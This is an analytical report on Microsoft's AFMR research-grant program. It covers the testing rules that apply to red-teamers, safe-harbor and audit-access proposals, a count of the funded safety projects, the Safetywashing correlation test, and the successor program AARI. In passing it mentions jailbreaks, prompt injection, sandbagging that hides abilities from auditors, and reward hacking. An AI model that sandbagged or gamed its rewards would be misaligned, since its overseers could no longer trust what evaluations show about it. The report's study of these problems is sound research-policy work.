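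By July 2024, Microsoft had added an exception in the later *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* that let customers produce otherwise prohibited content to evaluate and improve their own safety systems. They could also produce it to test Microsoft's generative AI services, within the limits of Microsoft's rules for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system).

Microsoft's *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement* were a poor fit for testing generative AI. As of May 2024, they covered Azure in general but did not list generative AI, and they prohibited automated tests that generate a lot of traffic. A tester who reported a valid flaw also had to keep it secret until Microsoft said it was fixed. This is standard practice for ordinary software bugs, but a jailbreak may never be completely fixed, in which case it isn't clear when the researcher may publish.

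Microsoft has since loosened the rules considerably. By April 2025 they covered generative AI services. Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct also allows fine-tuning on harmful content to prevent harmful output. But customers may use the resulting content only for internal evaluation and reporting, which, read strictly, rules out a public dataset of successful jailbreaks.

In the 2026 testing rules, Microsoft encourages people to try to bypass a model's restrictions and report what they find. Two other provisions could still catch academic work:

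- A tester must report a flaw at once and may not exploit it beyond a first demonstration. A benchmark like TrustLLM has to repeat its attacks, because one success shows only that an attack can work and not how often it does.
- Testers may not extract training data or model weights. TrustLLM's privacy tests include leaks of training data.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service, written to deter misuse, also deter honest testing because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked AI developers to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers (a legal safe harbor) and to protect those researchers' accounts from suspension (a technical safe harbor).

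Microsoft's 2026 rules refer to a legal safe harbor for good-faith security testing, but violations can still lead to suspension, and Microsoft reserves the right to respond to anything that looks malicious, whatever the tester intended. Its related bounty program offers up to $30,000 for some flaws, but it covers only technical vulnerabilities in Copilot. A researcher who gets a model to write contemptuous dialogue about Dalits has found something important, but it's hard to say whether it counts as a security vulnerability.

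Because attackers could claim to be researchers, it makes sense to attach conditions, such as reporting findings promptly and not accessing other people's data. That risk is a weaker reason to leave the decision entirely to the company being tested, which has an interest in the outcome.

### Is an API enough for an audit?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, the kind an API gives, is not enough for a rigorous audit. They pointed out that an auditor with access to weights, activations and gradients can run stronger attacks, interpret the model and fine-tune it. They also wanted auditors to see documents, data and the company's own test results.

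The case for access beyond prompting is strongest for rare or hidden behavior. An auditor with an API can try only so many prompts, and the model may still misbehave on one the auditor did not try. Fine-tuning the model or examining its activations might reveal an ability masked by sandbagging, though neither is guaranteed to work.

Companies have serious reasons to keep model weights private. The GPT-4 report withholds details of the model's design and training, citing competition and safety. A company can suspend an API account, but it can't recall weights once someone has copied them. Zhao and colleagues' results support this caution, since a model that readily learns unsafe content from a customer's data will also learn it from someone who trains it on such content deliberately.

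This argument supports withholding the weights of a dangerous model, but it is weaker against letting a few auditors study the model on the company's own machines, where they could run approved experiments without taking the weights away. Casper and colleagues also discuss this arrangement. The company would still have a competitive reason to refuse, but the public has less cause to defer to that reason.

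AFMR was a research grant, and Microsoft never presented it as an audit. Grantees depended on Microsoft, which chose the projects, supplied the credits, set the rules and could withdraw access. Longpre and colleagues considered such access programs an inadequate substitute for independent access, partly because the programs are not independent of the companies' incentives.

Grantees published unflattering results about the models the program offered. Chen and Shu, for instance, reported how easily ChatGPT would rewrite false stories. Direct censorship is probably a smaller worry than the program's effect on which questions researchers choose. A researcher with four months of credits has good reason to choose a question that the API can answer, and there is no way to count the other projects that might have been proposed.

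## How much of the funded work bore on safety

By this report's count, Microsoft lists 223 different projects under AFMR's nine themes. Safety was the main aim of 23 of them, or 10%, including Ren's project on fine-tuning but not Harvard's astronomy tool. Adding 24 projects on fairness and on AI's effects on society raises the share to 21%.

### The rule

The count uses Microsoft's summary of each project and ignores both its theme and its list of related papers. Each project goes into one of these categories, according to its main stated aim (safety, capabilities and applications keep their earlier definitions):

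- Safety, including projects mainly about false statements by models.
- Fairness and society: studying or reducing a model's bias against groups or cultures, or studying how AI affects people.
- General evaluation: measuring what models can do or explaining how they work, without a stated safety purpose.
- Capabilities, including work on languages that models handle badly.
- Applications, including tests of whether a model can do another field's work.

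The strict safety share includes only the safety category. The broad share also includes the fairness and society category, which is generous because that category contains an economic study of which jobs AI could automate.

The theme pages have 225 entries, but two are repeats. A project on writing stage plays with AI appears twice under Creativity and Design, and a materials-science project appears under Domain applications as well as Scientific Discovery and Innovation. The table includes each project once.

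| Theme | Safety | Fairness and society | General evaluation | Capabilities | Applications | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Advancement | 5 | 0 | 6 | 23 | 8 | 42 |
| Benchmarks, Evaluation and Measurement | 6 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 3 | 39 |
| Responsible AI | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Multimodal and Crossmodal Learning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Cognition and Societal Benefits | 5 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 46 | 60 |
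| Creativity and Design | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Multicultural Analysis and Empowerment | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Scientific Discovery and Innovation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Domain applications | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| All | 23 | 24 | 26 | 46 | 104 | 223 |

Applications make up 47% of the projects, mostly because the health and education theme is large. Capabilities research makes up another 21%, twice safety's share.

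The goal a project falls under is a poor guide to its category. Microsoft put four themes under its alignment goal: Model Advancement, benchmarks, Responsible AI and, according to Microsoft's *AFMR Multimodal and Crossmodal Learning*, the multimodal theme. Those four themes contain 106 projects, of which 17 are mainly about safety and 37 are capabilities research. The other six safety projects are under the goals for human interactions and scientific discovery.

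Someone else applying the same rule would probably classify a few projects differently. Moving five into or out of the safety category changes the strict share by about two percentage points. A looser rule makes a bigger difference. Roughly 25 projects in the last three categories mention a safety benefit as a side aim, such as fewer false statements or a model that is easier to interpret. Counting them would raise the broad share to just under a third.

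### The 23 safety projects

| Subject | Projects | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or attacker-induced behavior | 8 | Aditya, De Choudhury, Evans, Gong, Kumar, Poria, Ren, Sekharan |
| False statements | 5 | Chang, Hu, Shu, van der Schaar, Whang |
| Alignment with people's preferences or needs | 5 | Hale, Hashimoto, Joe-Wong, Jurafsky, Mei |
| Oversight, auditing and trustworthiness tests | 5 | Hernández-Orallo, Koyejo, Rajanala, Sun, Xu |

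Some of these projects would study attacks on models and defenses against them. For example, Neil Gong's group at Duke University planned to measure how well models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker's text diverts a model from its task, and to develop better defenses.

James Evans at the University of Chicago proposed a guardrail based on simulated public opinion. Before an AI system began a task, a language model would predict how different groups would react to the planned actions. The system would stop if the model predicted that the relevant public would widely find an action unacceptable. This could catch an obviously outrageous plan, but it depends on accurate predictions and could miss dangerous actions that people don't find objectionable.

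Munmun De Choudhury's group at Georgia Tech studied a safety risk that ordinary users already face. The group worked with clinicians to audit chatbots used for mental health support. According to Microsoft Research, it compared the chatbots' replies with how peer supporters might answer, looking for poor advice and misinformation as well as useful help.

Shiyu Chang's project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used what the summary calls a "belief tree" to detect false statements:

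1. Take a statement that a model has written.
2. Build a tree of logically related statements beneath it.
3. Estimate how strongly the model believes each one.
4. Pass those beliefs up the tree to judge whether the original statement is true.

A complicated claim may be harder to judge directly than the simpler claims around it. If the model rejects most of what would have to be true for its claim to hold, that is a reason to doubt the claim. But a model with a consistent set of false beliefs could still pass, so the method can't replace checking against outside evidence.

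Two Stanford projects dealt with human feedback. Sanmi Koyejo's project would add another layer of evaluators to assess, in ordinary language, how well a model's outputs agree. Most feedback methods record only a simple choice, not the evaluator's reasons for it. Tatsunori Hashimoto's project would use simulated feedback to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), including reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what people wanted.

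Scott Hale's project at the University of Oxford planned to collect feedback from real people in more than 35 countries on answers from more than 20 models. The MaxMin-RLHF experiments lacked this kind of evidence. Qiaozhu Mei at the University of Michigan also planned to align models with a wide range of preferences. Both projects are listed under Cognition and Societal Benefits, although their summaries describe alignment more directly than most of the summaries under the alignment goal.

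None of the 23 summaries mentions loss of control, models that deceive their testers, or dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons, and neither does the fall 2023 call. Hashimoto's interest in reward hacking and Hernández-Orallo's plan for scalable oversight come closest to these topics.

### The Responsible AI theme

Six of the 11 Responsible AI projects concern safety, the highest proportion of any theme. The other 17 safety projects, about three quarters of the total, fall under other themes.

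Besides the projects by Aditya, Kumar, Ren and Shu, two others in the theme meet the safety rule. Sailaja Rajanala at Monash University Malaysia proposed auditing language models to understand how they reach decisions and to find biases and ethical violations. The audit would add causal and logical reasoning to a method that selects relevant facts and then draws conclusions from them. Soujanya Poria at the Singapore University of Technology and Design proposed comparing ordinary models with safer versions on safety tests and standard benchmarks. The comparison would show how much general performance a developer gives up by making a model safer.

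Two more projects are about bias. Qingyun Wu's team at Pennsylvania State University planned to have several AI agents work with a person, so that one agent could correct another's blind spots. Yunhe Feng at the University of North Texas worked on image generators that show too narrow a range of people. Feng's system would look up population figures, such as those from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and rewrite the user's prompt so that the images matched them. An earlier version of the system has its own entry under the multimodal theme. The two versions count as separate projects because their methods differ, though they overlap heavily.

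The remaining three are applications, for different reasons:

- Xiang (Susie) Zhao's assistant would answer questions and summarize documents about environmental justice. It uses AI for a responsible purpose, but the project isn't about making the AI itself responsible. NNPA, an association of Black-owned US newspapers, nevertheless described the grant as being for research on responsible AI.
- Faysal Hossain Shezan's project at the University of Texas at Arlington would use GPT-4 to guide a program that searches ordinary software for vulnerabilities. This could make software more secure without changing how language models behave.
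- Tao Wang's project at the University of North Texas would examine how wireless networks share out their capacity. This fits the theme better than it first appears to, because neural networks increasingly make those decisions. Microsoft describes a toolkit to explain the decisions, find weak points that attackers could use, and develop countermeasures.

Wang's project is borderline because it could count under the rule as oversight of an AI system, but the systems involved run wireless networks and are not foundation models. Including it in the strict share would raise that share by less than half a percentage point.

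### When the papers don't match the summary

Carlee Joe-Wong's project at Carnegie Mellon University had a stated safety aim of "improving alignment" with human goals. The plan was to combine several language models and learn from human feedback which to use, while keeping costs down. One of the two papers that Microsoft Research lists under the project is about model cascades on a limited budget. A cascade typically tries a cheap model first and turns to a more expensive one only if necessary. The other is about simulating people who take part in automated systems. Judging by these papers, the project was closer to capabilities research.

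Furong Huang's project counts as capabilities research because its summary is about models that make sequences of decisions. But the 19 papers listed under it include two on alignment through human feedback, one of them MaxMin-RLHF, and several on protecting decision-making systems from attack. Others deal with fairness, AI-written text and image watermarks.

Several other projects have more safety research among their papers than in their summaries:

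- Haohan Wang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign proposed a team of AI agents to do scientific research, but two of the four papers listed are about jailbreaks.
- Cihang Xie at the University of California, Santa Cruz, proposed testing how reliably models follow step-by-step procedures. The list of papers includes a safety benchmark for models that interpret images, as well as work on jailbreaks.
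- Tobias Gerstenberg at Stanford mainly planned to study causal and moral reasoning, but the papers include two on aligning language models.
- Thomas Griffiths at Princeton proposed applying methods from cognitive science to language models. One listed paper is about conflicts between honesty and helpfulness.
- Alan Ritter at Georgia Tech proposed extracting data from tables in scientific papers. Two of the listed papers are about protecting personal information.

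Moving these five projects and Huang's into the safety category, and Joe-Wong's out, would bring it to 28 projects, or 13% of the total. The summaries therefore probably understate how much safety research the grantees did. But they may not understate how much safety research AFMR paid for, because a professor can have several grants and Microsoft may have listed papers from all of them.

Searching the pages for the word "alignment" would give an even less reliable count. Yong Jae Lee's project at the University of Wisconsin-Madison is about "aligning" models that handle images and text. In that field, alignment usually means matching visual information with language, which has little to do with human values. In the project summary, Lee also promises to explore how to reduce risks and harms, but only as one of several questions about the model.

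### Which papers the grants supported

Microsoft's lists of papers can't show what AFMR paid for. One paper listed under Ritter's project, *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, dates from October 2021, a year and a half before the program launched, so no AFMR grant can have paid for the original work.

Some papers also appear under more than one project. Microsoft lists *TrustLLM* under both Lichao Sun's project and Yixuan Zhang's project at William & Mary on emotional intelligence. The study of caste and hiring appears twice on the benchmarks page. At least three other papers are also listed twice, on prompting with computer code, discussions among several models, and reasoning about time series. Adding up the lists would count all five papers twice.

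A double listing isn't necessarily a mistake, since a paper may have authors at two universities, each with a grant, but it makes it harder to tell what each grant contributed. A long list of papers doesn't mean a project was large or closely tied to its stated subject. Poria's safety project, for instance, includes a paper on generating music from text.

Acknowledgments are better evidence. Of twelve papers from the groups of Shu, Tanushree Mitra, Huang, Sun, Stoica, Hernández-Orallo, Han, Chaudhari and Ren, six mention AFMR by that name or an early version of it. Four acknowledge other or unspecified support from Microsoft, including the SmoothQuant paper, which credits AFMR's predecessor. The other two, MaxMin-RLHF and the first radiology study, don't mention Microsoft.

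Even a clear acknowledgment doesn't show how much the grant mattered. A few thousand dollars of credits may have been essential to a study or a small convenience. Readers could tell only if Microsoft published how many credits each group used and what for.

### Projects are not dollars

The count gives every project the same weight, although funding probably varied between projects. Microsoft has not published its spending on each project. Including its cash component, one award in the round for minority-serving institutions could be worth three and a half times as much as the largest grants in the fall 2023 call.

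Some applicants also asked for more than the limit in that call. Aditya Vashistha at Cornell requested $30,000 in credits for a project on how well models understand Indian culture, according to the project's summary. Microsoft Research does not say how much the project received.

None of the ten titles in the first round for minority-serving institutions mentioned safety or alignment, so weighting the count by funding might lower the safety share. Weighting might also raise the share if Microsoft later gave larger amounts to successful safety projects.

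The summaries are also limited because most describe what researchers proposed to do. A team that promised a safety benchmark may never have built it, while another may have found an unexpected safety problem while studying something else. The pages also changed over time, so a count from another date could differ slightly. Microsoft had revised the Model Advancement page 60 times by August 2025.

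### Microsoft's annual report

Microsoft mentioned "hundreds of projects" in its 2024 annual report, which is accurate for the program overall, but even the broad count includes only 47 safety projects.

Listing safety and alignment first also makes them seem more prominent than they are. Applications outnumber safety projects by more than four to one.

Microsoft could reasonably say that "safety and alignment" meant everything under its alignment goal, which would be 106 projects, or nearly half the program. That definition would also include SmoothQuant and research on faster image models. The annual report has no separate category for capabilities research, so a reader would not learn that it accounted for 46 projects, a large part of the program.

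### Safetywashing

A project intended to improve safety may not make AI safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues proposed checking whether scores on safety tests rise as models become more capable in general. If they do, a company can improve its score without doing any work on safety. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements like these as progress on safety.

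Their test has three steps:

1. Run many models on a range of ordinary ability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and mathematics.
2. Combine the results into one ability score for each model, weighted to capture as much as possible of the variation among models.
3. Calculate how closely the models' ranking on a safety benchmark matches their ranking on ability.

The match is a Spearman rank correlation. With *n* models and no ties, it is:

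ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A result of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The following example uses five invented models.

| Model | Rank on ability | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 5 |
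| S | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For test A, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For test B, they add up to 14, so the correlation is 0.3. A developer could expect a better score on test A just by building a more capable model, while test B mostly measures something else.

Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many well-known safety benchmarks, including tests of moral knowledge and a popular test of truthfulness, closely track a model's general ability. Scores on tests of social bias tracked ability much less closely. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more able models did worse because they knew more that could help someone cause harm. They argued that safety research should concentrate on problems that improve little, or get worse, as models become more able.

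AFMR's projects on false statements are the most open to this criticism, since a model that knows more will usually make fewer factual errors. Without those five projects, the strict safety share would fall to 8%. The criticism would probably apply to only part of TrustLLM, since its false-premise scores depend on knowledge but its jailbreak scores don't simply improve with a model's ability.

The safety benefit can be real even if the correlation is high. A patient is better off if a model stops inventing symptoms, whether that comes from safety training or better general knowledge. But the correlation weakens the case for giving that work scarce safety funding, because developers already have commercial reasons to make models more accurate.

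The correlation may also arise because the companies with the most capable models tend to have the most money for safety training. Capability and safety could then rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. A test across many companies' models can't easily separate these explanations. The result can also depend on which models are tested, particularly if a new training method makes the best models more capable but less safe.

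Another reply is that the test judges benchmarks, while much safety research tries a method on one model. Mengye Ren's group, for example, compared the same model with and without a filter for unsafe training data. Both versions started with the same ability, so a better starting model can't explain the drop in toxicity. Researchers should still check how the method affects ability, but a correlation across different models wouldn't be the right test.

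A low correlation also does not prove that a benchmark measures safety, because even random scores would have a correlation near zero. The test is most useful as a warning about benchmarks that people use to claim progress. A benchmark that passes still needs evidence that its scores predict harm in real use.

### AFMR's successor

AFMR's successor, Agentic AI Research and Innovation (AARI), has three separate goals: safety and responsibility, useful applications, and a better understanding of how AI agents work. Microsoft Research puts robustness and efficiency under the last of these. A project like SmoothQuant, which shared a heading with work on human values under AFMR, could therefore be listed separately under AARI.

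The safety goal is still broad. It covers tools for designing agents responsibly and how workers direct teams of agents or take direction from them. The second topic could include safety research on human control or a study of office productivity.

Of AARI's twelve projects, five have titles that name safety, security or risk, or promise early warning of failure.

| Project | University lead |
|---|---|
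| AgentGuard: Early-Warning and Routing for Predictable Agentic AI on Azure | Peter Romero, Universitat Politècnica de València |
| Agentic Verifiers: Provably Safe Test-time scaling for Reasoning Models | Somak Aditya, Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur |
| CuRA: Culture-Conditioned Routing for Safe Agentic AI | Roy Ka-Wei Lee, Singapore University of Technology and Design |
| Quantifying and Mitigating Emerging Risks in Multi-Agent Collaboration | Diyi Yang, Stanford University |
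| Towards the Psychological Security of Agentic AI | Tanzeem Choudhury, Cornell University |

Five out of twelve is 42%, about four times AFMR's strict share. The comparison is rough because Microsoft lists only titles and researchers for AARI projects, and reclassifying one project would change the share by eight percentage points. At least two of the five are uncertain. "Psychological security" might refer to the people who use agents or to how easily someone can manipulate the agents.

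AgentGuard could also be mainly about reliability. Its title suggests a system that predicts when an agent is likely to fail and sends the task elsewhere, perhaps to a better model. That would improve safety if it stopped an agent from deleting the wrong files, but it might only save an Azure customer from paying for a failed job. The safety benefit depends largely on whether the system predicts harmful actions as well as failure to finish a task, since an agent can complete its task and still do damage.

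AARI pairs every university lead with a Microsoft researcher. The pairing could help with the access problems that limited AFMR's grantees, because a colleague inside the company may be able to arrange tests that an ordinary customer can't. It also makes the work less independent, which matters most when a project tests the safety of a Microsoft product.
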